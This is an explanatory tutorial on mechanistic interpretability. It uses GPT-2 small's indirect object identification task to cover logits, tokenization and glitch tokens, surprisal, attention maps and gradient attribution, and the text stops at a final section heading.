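# Inspecting how language models handle individual tokens, and testing whether the explanation is right

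## How a model produces a token, and what it means to explain one

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol that the model handles as one unit. To produce a chatbot's reply, a program repeatedly runs the model, picks a token using the probabilities and adds it to the text.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how the network gets from the text to the probabilities. Researchers use interactive tools to see what happens inside a model at each token, and they run experiments in which they change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output. They can form an idea in minutes with the tools, but they usually need the experiments to find out whether it is right.

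### From text to logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. This section shows how they work using one unfinished sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019.

The sentence splits into fourteen tokens: thirteen words and a comma. "Mary" is at position 2, "John" at positions 4 and 10, and the final "to" at position 14. For each token, the model looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers learned in training, and adds a second vector that encodes the position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this view of the architecture, and most later work in the field uses it.

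GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer adds to the stream twice, first through its attention heads and then through its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, with h for the residual stream:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds to the stream rather than overwriting it, so a component can cancel what an earlier one wrote only by adding a vector that points in the opposite direction.

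An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, twelve in each layer. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. To update position 14, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position from 1 to 14, then converts the results into weights that add up to 1. These weights determine how much each position contributes. The head uses them to average the value vectors, which carry the information being moved, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position 14.

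Attention heads cannot use information from later positions, which limits the possible explanations of how the model completes the sentence. At position 2, the model cannot detect that John will appear twice. The repetition can first affect the model's computation at position 10. Only attention can carry information about the repetition, or the name "Mary", to position 14, where the model makes its prediction.

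The MLP, by contrast, transforms the vector at each position separately. It widens the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and projects the result back to the original width. Roughly speaking, according to Barez and colleagues, attention heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

After the twelfth layer, the model rescales the vector at position 14 and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The dot product of the rescaled vector with a token's vector is that token's logit, its raw score as the next token before the model converts the scores into probabilities.

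Because the final vector is a sum, a logit can also be written as a sum, and a researcher can calculate how much each head and each MLP contributed to the score of "Mary". The rescaling depends on the whole vector, so these contributions only make sense with the scale held fixed at its value for that run. They also include only what a component writes directly to the output. A head may also have changed what later heads and MLPs did, and this indirect effect can be larger than the direct one.

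Newer models keep this design but change some components. Barez and colleagues mention Llama 3, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3, which replaces the single MLP with a set of smaller "experts", only a few of which handle any given token. The discussion of logits and residual streams below also applies to these models, though the calculations are harder to keep track of.

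### From logits to probabilities

The last step is a function called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then divides each of these values by the sum of them all, so the results are all positive and add up to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary held only three candidates, with logits 5, 4 and 2. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 54.6 and 7.4, which sum to 210.4. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 (they don't add up to exactly 1 because of rounding). The first candidate's logit is 1 higher than the second's, so it is about 2.7 times as probable. A logit difference of 1 always multiplies the odds between two candidates by about 2.7, and a difference of 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

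If the third logit rises from 2 to 5 and the others stay the same, the first candidate's probability drops from 0.71 to 0.42, although its own logit is unchanged and it is still 2.7 times as probable as the second. Researchers who want to know how a model chooses between two particular tokens therefore usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of one candidate minus that of the other. This difference doesn't depend on the logits of any other tokens. Unlike a probability, it can also be split into contributions from the separate components, subject to the cautions above.

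### The sentence about Mary and John

GPT-2 small completes the sentence with "Mary". The grammatical name for what it has to find is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, and the task is known as indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose it because a simple rule solves it:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
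2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the name that remains.

To measure how well the model does, they generated 100,000 sentences from fifteen templates, filling in names, places and objects that are each a single token. The templates come in both name orders, "Mary and John" and "John and Mary", so a model that always picked the first name or always picked the second would be right only about half the time. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of the sentences. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the indirect object.

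The mean probability of the correct name, however, was only 49%. With such high odds against "John", that name can hold only a percent or two of the probability in a typical sentence, so most of the probability that "Mary" doesn't get must go to tokens other than the two names. Researchers measure the task as a choice between those names, and an explanation of that choice may not explain how the model comes to expect a name at all.

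GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is orders of magnitude smaller than the systems in commercial use. Wang and colleagues compare it to a model organism in biology, a species that scientists study in great detail because what they learn from it carries over to others. Anyone can download the model and run thousands of experiments on it cheaply. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same model and task because a one-token answer is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and new results can be checked against an existing literature. That last reason is probably the best one for teaching. A beginner who runs a method on the Mary sentence and gets a strange answer can use published results to find out whether the problem is in the method or in how they applied it.

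The comparison with biology has limits, which Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. An ideal model organism would also have open training data, a repeatable training process and several copies trained from different random starts, and GPT-2 meets only some of the conditions on their list. They also worry that a field which keeps to small models and tidy tasks will develop methods that fail on anything else. There was an early hint of this when Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up. A small set of heads again directly influenced the logits, but not all of those heads attended to the two names, and the behaviour looked more complicated. A finding about the Mary sentence in GPT-2 small is therefore good evidence about that model and a reasonable source of guesses about others.

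### What counts as an explanation

Suppose a tool shows that one head, at position 14, puts most of its attention weight on "Mary". This is a readout, and it is correct if the software has no bugs. That the head supplies the answer by copying "Mary" to the output is a hypothesis added by the person using the tool. The weight shows where the head attends but not what it writes. Wang and colleagues found two heads that attend to the names much as the copying heads do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to.

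A hypothesis begins to count as an explanation when it has made a prediction that could have failed. Some predictions of the three-step rule can be tested without access to the model's internals. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors, since the rule would discard both names. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the part that introduces the two people and the part in which John hands something over. The mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored the wrong name higher in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. To check whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they added one that repeated "John" instead, and the error rate was 0.4%.

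This test only partly supports the rule. Repetition matters in the direction the rule predicts. But when both names were repeated, the rule gave no basis for choosing between them, and GPT-2 small still ranked the right one higher about three times in four, so it must be using something else as well. Even a perfect score would not have shown which heads and MLPs produce the answers, because many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern. To find out, a researcher has to intervene inside the model.

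The standard terms for judging an explanation are plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people and a faithful one as one that accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper calls a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case. In its example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

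They argue that asking people whether an explanation seems good therefore cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanation doesn't measure faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight misdescribes what the model did.

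*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 describes how GPT-2 small handles the well-known Mary sentence. The answer is fluent, well organised and broadly right, but it contains two errors. It credits the original research to Anthropic, when it came from Redwood Research. It also states that one group of heads suppresses the logit of the subject's name, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the group acts a step earlier, by steering other heads' attention away from that name. A reader who didn't know the original paper could not spot either error from the prose.

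Researchers have no direct measure of faithfulness because there is no independent record of a model's "reasoning" to compare an explanation with. They rely on indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a single counterexample shows little. It is more useful to ask how far, and for which inputs, an explanation holds. The three-step rule does rather well by this standard. It is very good on ordinary sentences and noticeably worse when both names repeat.

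The field's incentives have not always favoured such care. Sharkey and colleagues write that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Barez and colleagues complain that papers tend to show how understandable an explanation is and give less attention to whether it matches the mechanism, which rewards persuasiveness.

The remedy is mostly to do things in the right order. Sharkey and colleagues break the work into three steps: divide the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test the hypotheses. To explain a single prediction, such as "Mary" at position 14, the researcher first inspects the model with tools that display tokens, probabilities, attention and the contents of intermediate layers. The researcher then writes down a claim definite enough for some result to contradict it, and tests it by intervening on the model. The most common intervention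 is activation patching, which replaces a value inside one run of the model with the corresponding value from another run and measures the change in output. Finally, the researcher judges how much of the claim the result supports. If the claim fails, the researcher looks for a better hypothesis or a different way of dividing up the model.

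## Looking at tokens and next-token probabilities

The first step in explaining a model's output is to check its input. The model receives a list of token numbers instead of the letters and spaces a person reads, and differences between the two can change its answer.

### Token boundaries

Most current models split text with byte-pair encoding. The program that does the splitting, called the tokenizer, starts from small units, such as single bytes, and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs, following a ranked list of rules learned from a sample of text. Common strings end up as one token, while rare ones remain split into several. A tokenizer viewer displays the result, usually as coloured blocks with an ID number for each token.

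The space before a word is normally part of that word's token. In the sentence about Mary and John, the token at position 2 is " Mary", including the space, and GPT-2 encodes "Mary" differently without it. A researcher who looks up "Mary" instead of " Mary" after "gave a drink to" will find a tiny probability and may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the task. A stray space at the end of the prompt causes a similar problem, because the usual next token already starts with a space.

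Tokenizers often split numbers and rare words in places where a reader would not. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026), a blog post that tried to identify an anonymous model's maker by counting its tokens, reports that the fifteen-digit number 123456789012345 took nine tokens. Yesilyurt (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering the OpenAI's GPT-5 Tokenizer*, found that OpenAI's newer tokenizer splits "ChatGPT" into "Chat" and "GPT" before it applies any merge rules. The newer tokenizer also used 21 tokens for an Arabic text that took 70 in GPT-2's encoding. Per-token averages are therefore not comparable between models with different tokenizers.

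The software around a chat model inserts special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, so a viewer that displays only the typed message leaves out part of the input. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) describes very strange replies from Claude Opus 5 to a message consisting of "see the below" and a dash. The replies read like a continuation of the user's message, and Hruss suspects that the model treats the user's turn as unfinished. This is a guess, since the public can't inspect the model's internals.

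### Glitch tokens

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped GPT tokens by the similarity of their embeddings, the vectors the model looks up for each token. They kept finding odd strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan", near the centre of the whole set of embeddings. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". A GPT-3 model responded to other strings they had found there with evasions, unrelated words and insults.

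To count these tokens, they asked the GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens. They then tested ChatGPT on the few thousand that GPT-3 had failed to repeat, and it failed on 374. They classed 133 of these as truly weird and the other 241 as "merely confused". The confused ones were mostly fragments of familiar words, such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty".

They tentatively suggested that the tokenizer was built from different text than the model was trained on. Commenters on the *SolidGoldMagikarp* post traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards one comment at a time. The usernames of the most active members would have appeared often enough to get their own tokens. If the developers then filtered those comments out of the training text, the model would have had almost no chance to learn how to handle those tokens. Under-training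 is now the standard explanation, and Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, studied many models and developed ways to detect under-trained tokens automatically.

The position of the embeddings turned out to be a less dependable sign. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, also found that glitch tokens cluster, but the detector they built on this averaged only 63% recall. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found odd tokens in OpenAI's newer vocabulary whose embeddings were unusually large and far from the average. When asked to repeat an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". A completely untrained embedding would be unlikely to produce something so close in meaning, so the model probably saw this token rarely in training rather than never.

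Recent counts are much higher, partly because the definition has widened. Tang, Qi and colleagues (*GlitchPatch*, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it out and count its characters. They called a token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks, and 12% to 19.5% of each vocabulary qualified. For 15% to 29% of the tokens they detected, the model failed only the counting task, which is a much milder problem than reading " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". They also cite the Claude Opus 5 case as a glitch token, although ordinary words and punctuation triggered it.

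Tang and colleagues' repair is more informative than the count. Before the text reaches the model, a program replaces the glitch token with normal tokens that spell exactly the same characters. This fixed 85% of the failures on average, so in those cases the problem was the token, not the string. But the 85% comes from searching for the best split of each token. Undoing only the last merge fixed about 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it. Changing how text is split can also cause failures. When they deleted the merge rule that produces the glitch token "rastructure", the ordinary token "Infrastructure" broke into three pieces and began to fail.

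### Surprisal, entropy and coloured text

Once the boundaries are clear, the next thing to look at is the probability distribution that softmax produces at each position. The surprisal of a token measures how unexpected it was:

surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 0.125 has a surprisal of 3 bits, because 0.125 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5. The sum of the surprisals of all the tokens in a passage is the surprisal of the whole passage, which determines its probability.

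Entropy is the surprisal the model should expect on average, before anyone knows which token comes next:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For the three-token example in the previous section, with probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, the entropy is about 1.03 bits. If all three were equally likely, it would be 1.58 bits.

Surprisal and entropy are most useful together. When both are high, it usually means that many continuations were reasonable and the text took one of them. If surprisal is high but entropy is low, the model had put nearly all its probability on something else, so these tokens are good places to start an investigation.

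*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) is a display of this kind, designed to help people recognise machine-written text. It runs a detection model over a passage and colours each word by its rank among the model's predictions: green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Hovering over a word shows the five most likely candidates with their probabilities, and a graph at the top plots the entropies. The design is based on the idea that text generators mostly pick from the top of the distribution, while people choose lower-ranked words more often. In the paper's comparison, human-written texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as generated texts.

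They tested it on 35 students, who judged five texts without the colours and then five with them. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72%. The coloured round always came second, after a short tutorial, so some of the gain may have come from the tutorial or from practice. The generated texts came from 2019 systems, so the result doesn't show how well the method would detect text from current ones.

Colouring words by rank hides large differences in probability. A top-ranked word is green whether its probability is 0.9 or 0.03, a difference of nearly 5 bits of surprisal. Researchers can also easily look at the wrong position. The colour on a word reflects a prediction the model made one token earlier, so to explain the surprisal of "Mary" at position 15, a researcher has to look at the activations at position 14.

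### Branching, and some common misreadings

Branching means cutting the text at some point, forcing a different next token and letting the model continue from there. Doing this for each candidate token produces a set of possible answers, which are often what the researcher wants to study.

Looking at the probabilities also guards against mistaking one sampled answer for the whole distribution. This risk remains even at temperature 0, where the program always picks the top-scoring token. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model at temperature 0 to repeat the string " guiActiveUn". It answered "You are not a robot." about as often as "You are a banana.", so a single run would have shown only one of these answers. They guess that the leading candidates had nearly equal logits, so that tiny rounding errors decided between them.

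Probability can also be split among different wordings of the same answer. Suppose a model is asked whether a claim is true, and it gives "No" a probability of 0.35, "Yes" 0.30, "Yeah" 0.15 and "Correct" 0.10. "No" is the top token, but the probabilities of the three tokens that express agreement add up to 0.55.

The first token of an answer can also mislead because the most likely answer doesn't always start with the most likely token. Suppose a model has to name a city and gives "New" a probability of 0.45 and "Paris" 0.40. If "York" follows "New" 60% of the time and "Delhi" 40%, then New York has a probability of 0.27 and New Delhi 0.18, so Paris is the most likely answer. Similarly, a reply may start with "Yes" and then retract most of that agreement. To estimate the probability of an answer, one has to multiply the token probabilities within each possible wording, then add the results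 for wordings that mean the same thing. When there are too many wordings, it is easier to sample a few hundred replies and count how often each answer appears.

A persuasive paragraph after a forced "No" is weak evidence that the model was inclined to say no, because models usually continue fluently from whatever they are given. The probability the model assigned to "No" is better evidence.

### People are poor judges of the next token

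People are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token, so a guess in these displays that doesn't look sensible to a reader may still be a good one. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had sixty participants work through passages of web text, guessing each next token and then seeing the right one. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and even GPT-Neo-125M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small, beat every participant. Practice seemed to make little difference, as seven people who each made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

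Some of the gap exists because tokens are an awkward unit for people. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, but this filter also removed many rare names, so they could not tell how much of the change was due to tokenization.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to tokens, not just to guess the top one, so a second experiment compared probabilities. Participants saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. The researchers used the answers to estimate human perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprisal, and people again did worse than small models. This evidence is weaker because participants could choose only from eleven preset percentages, some found the scoring confusing, and people who are bad at stating probabilities score worse even if they predict language well.

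People still write more coherent text than GPT-2 does. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to assign the right probability to every plausible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people partly because they store more general knowledge, and that a model can predict well and still plan poorly.

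A prediction that looks odd to a person may rest on a regularity in the text that the person has missed. It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that a model that predicts the word a reader would have chosen did so in the same way as the reader.

### Changing one token of the input

The easiest way to test such an assumption is to change one input token and run the model again. For example, replacing the second "John" with "Mary" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John" but keeps the sentence length and every other token the same. GPT-2 small should easily get both versions right, since it does well with the names in either order. If its prediction flips, the token at position 10 must have caused the change, since nothing else in the input is different.

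Masking a token hides it from the model instead of replacing it. In some browser-based viewers for GPT-2, clicking a token reruns the model with that token masked. The viewer then marks in green the predictions that the token had made more likely and in red those it had made less likely.

The result of replacing or removing a token depends on what takes its place. Replacing "John" with "Mary" measures the effect of having one name rather than the other, while masking "John" measures the effect of having a name there at all. Deleting it shifts every later token to a new position, which may itself affect the output. A masked or garbled sentence may also be so unlike the training text that the model behaves oddly for that reason alone. A null result is hard to interpret too, because if two tokens carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing even though the model uses both.

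Even a clean result can fit more than one mechanism. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" would flip the answer of a model that avoids repeated names, but also of one that avoids the most recent name. Other edits can distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary that left "John" as the most recent name, so avoiding only the most recent name can't explain the errors that sentence caused. Neither edit shows which components of the model produce the answer.

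### What closed models reveal

Anyone who can send a prompt to a commercial model can edit the input, but access to token probabilities is much less consistent. OpenAI's interface, for example, can return them as natural logarithms, so a probability of 0.125 appears as −2.08. One developer showed a working request for the 20 most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4.1 nano.

Access to token probabilities is more restricted for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. According to the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requests for log probabilities from the original GPT-5 series generally fail with a message that reasoning models don't support them. For GPT-5.1 and some later models, users got them by setting the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 produced a server error when asked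 for more than one. Behaviour changed between users' tests, so these details may be out of date. OpenAI still lists "none" as a setting for GPT-5.6, but its page for GPT-6 Astra lists only levels from "low" to "max". If log probabilities are still available only with reasoning turned off, Astra can't return them at any setting.

In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer turns reasoning off to get the probability of a classification label and uses it as a measure of confidence. That probability is for an answer given without reasoning, and the same model might choose another label after reasoning.

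Twenty candidates out of 200,000 tokens are not enough to compute the exact entropy. These log probabilities also cover only text the model generates, whereas a GLTR-style display has to score text that someone else wrote. A researcher needs open weights, meaning a model whose parameters anyone can download, to score such text, mask a token inside the network, or feed in the same string split into different tokens. Open weights can occasionally help with a closed model as well. Finke found the Abkhaz glitch token by examining the embeddings of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and then tried it on GPT-5.

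## Attention maps and input attribution

Editing the input shows which tokens change a prediction, but not how their information reached the position where the model makes it. Attention maps show the routes that information could have taken. Input attribution methods instead score all the input tokens at once, usually with gradients.

### Reading an attention map

In each head, the weight that position i places on position j is

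a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here q and k are the query and key vectors, d is the number of entries in each (64 in GPT-2 small), and m runs from 1 to i. This is the same softmax that turns logits into probabilities, applied to positions instead of candidate tokens. Dividing by √d stops the scores from growing with d.

An attention map is the grid of these weights for one head and one text. Each row is a position that receives information, and each column is a position that supplies it. Each row adds up to 1, and the half above the diagonal is empty because a position can't receive information from later ones.

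BertViz is a widely used open-source viewer for attention weights. Its head view prints the text twice, side by side, and joins the tokens with lines that get darker as the weight increases. The model view shows a thumbnail of every head in every layer, which helps users quickly find heads with striking patterns. A third view splits the dot product of a query and a key into its element-by-element products.

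Some patterns are easy to recognise. For example, a previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token just before the current one, so its map has a bright stripe one step below the diagonal.

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the sentence about Mary and John, an induction head at the second "John" (position 10) would attend to "went" (position 5), because "went" followed the first "John". The induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which writes information into position 5 that the preceding token was "John". The query at position 10 then matches that information. Elhage and colleagues worked out this mechanism in small two-layer models. To find induction heads in a larger model, researchers often use a sequence of random tokens repeated once. If the sequence is 50 tokens long, an induction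 head attends 49 positions back throughout the second copy. Grammar can't explain this pattern because the tokens are random.

The name "induction head" describes what a head does on repeated text, but the head may play a different role in a given sentence. Wang and colleagues found that induction heads at the second "John" help signal to later heads that "John" is a repeat, which is different from predicting "went".

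An attention sink is a position, usually the first token, that gets a large share of the attention weight from many heads whatever the text is about. It usually appears on the map as a bright first column. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must add up to 1 even when there is no useful information to move, and every later position can attend to the first token. A sink normally stays in place when the first word is replaced, so replacing it is an easy way to check whether the pattern depends on that word, as beginners sometimes assume.

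### Why a large weight can move little information

The attention weight is only one factor in what a head writes to the residual stream. With v for the value vector and W_O for the output matrix, the head adds this to position i:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij W_O v_j

Suppose a head at position 14 attends to just three tokens and its value vectors have two entries. Its output matrix leaves the first entry unchanged and multiplies the second by 0.1.

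| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | After the output matrix | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.1, 0) | 0.07 |
| store | 0.20 | (0, 5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.10 |
| Mary | 0.10 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | 0.40 |

"When" gets 70% of the attention but supplies only about 12% of the total length of the contributions, because its value vector is very short, as value vectors at attention sinks often are. "Mary" gets 10% of the attention and supplies about 70% of the total length. The value vector at "store" is the longest, but the output matrix removes most of it.

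Even a long contribution has no direct effect on the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" if it points in a direction that favours neither name. The column labels are also only partly accurate, because by the middle layers the stream at the position of "Mary" contains information from the tokens before it as well as from the name.

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a browser interface that puts a contribution map next to each head's attention map. The contribution map scores how much each head-token pair influences the output of the whole attention block. A row of attention weights always adds up to 1, but a head's contributions add up to its overall importance at that step, so a head that does little there has a nearly blank contribution map. A sink with a small value vector should therefore look fainter in the contribution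 map than in the attention map.

The tool also works backwards from a chosen prediction, keeping only the connections whose importance exceeds a threshold the user sets. This helps in a model with thousands of heads, most of which have little to do with any given token. Tufanov and colleagues say the method is about 100 times faster than typical approaches based on activation patching, because it calculates importance from a single run without changing anything in the model. The map is a better hypothesis than raw attention, but it doesn't show whether the prediction would change without a given connection, so that still has to be tested.

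### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were arguing about attention maps before most of these tools existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied models that read a text with a recurrent network and then combined the results into a prediction with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

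*Attention is not Explanation* compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word, using Kendall's τ, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. The average agreement with gradients was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. With a simpler network that processes each word separately in place of the recurrent one, agreement on the film reviews rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the recurrent network, which mixes information from the whole text into every position before attention is applied.

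They then changed the attention weights in trained models directly. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. For classification tasks, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste", but alternative weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction. However, when a model had detected diabetes in a patient's notes, changing the weights did change the answer, probably because a few words in those notes are very strong evidence.

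Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the altered attention weights. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed those parameters and shuffled the weights or searched for new ones separately for each text, so no actual model had produced the altered weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention might provide one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

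"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the tasks needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on a news task only from 0.964 to 0.960. Shuffling the weights on that task reveals very little, since they hardly affect the result. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so attention did matter there.

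Next, they trained complete models to reproduce the original predictions while attending to different words. This worked, although the attention patterns were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found by searching separately for each text. To compare the patterns, they gave the weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. On IMDb, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. Results on two other tasks were similar, but on the fourth, which involved types of anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the original ones.

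Jain and Wallace established that a heatmap from such a model doesn't show that attention to the highlighted words caused the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter established that the learned weights are far from arbitrary, but their test with the simple network is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a word like "waste" is informative about a review whichever model is used. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their own results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful account.

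Neither set of numbers applies directly to transformers. The models in both papers had one attention layer just before the output, while GPT-2 small has twelve and a residual stream that carries information past all of them. Attention rollout combines layers by multiplying their maps to estimate how much of each input token reaches the final layer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still includes it as a baseline for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But rollout uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the value vectors, as a single map does.

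*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports similar results for language models. It examines why models sometimes use a word they have just been told not to use. Among the prompts that most strongly favored the forbidden word, average attention to that word was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many heads, so a few heads could behave differently, but they do rule out the simple explanation that the model fails because it doesn't attend to the instruction.

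Attention can still help spot errors. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), a score computed from the attention of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct predicted whether the model's answers to trivia questions were right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the score ranked them correctly about 86% of the time. Dropping the 50 top-ranked heads slightly improved the result, so the signal seems to be spread across many heads. The score doesn't identify what caused any particular error.

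### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods estimate how much each input token affects a chosen output, such as the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", without determining what each head does. In GPT-2 small, the gradient for a token is a list of 768 numbers, one for each entry of the token's embedding. Each number is the rate at which the output would change if that entry increased very slightly.

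Gradient times input multiplies each of these numbers by the corresponding entry of the embedding and adds up the products to get one score per token. The score estimates how much the output would drop if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly. The method takes one forward and one backward pass for the whole prompt, while masking takes a separate run for each token.

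The assumption of a straight line often fails. Take a function that equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives a score of 0, even though the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b, which stands for the absence of the input, to the actual input x:

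IG_i = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂x_i dα

F is the output under study, and α moves from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in the input, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores over all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(b). Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a number of steps, and a user can check whether there were enough steps by comparing the sum of the scores with F(x) − F(b).

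The baseline determines what the scores mean. With language models, researchers often use a zero vector or the embedding of a padding token. A zero baseline compares the prompt with no text, and the points along the path are mixtures that don't correspond to any real token, so the model may behave oddly there. Researchers can also use a matched prompt, such as the Mary sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary". This gives a well-defined comparison, but x − b is zero at every other position, so position 10 gets the entire score, which is the same number they would get by running the two prompts and subtracting.

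A token's score also depends on the choice of output. If a token raises the logits of both names equally, it can get a high score for the logit of "Mary" and a score of zero for the logit difference. Researchers also have to decide how to combine the 768 values for each token. Adding them keeps the sign but lets positive and negative values cancel, whereas taking the length of the vector prevents cancellation but loses the sign.

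Captum, a library from Facebook's AI researchers, implements these methods for models in general. Inseq, a library for models that generate text, produces a grid with a score for every pair of input token and generated token. Both make it easy to try several methods on the same prompt. Two heatmaps may differ only because they use different baselines or outputs, so these settings are worth recording. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, applies similar arithmetic to activations inside the model.

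### Testing attributions on scrambled models

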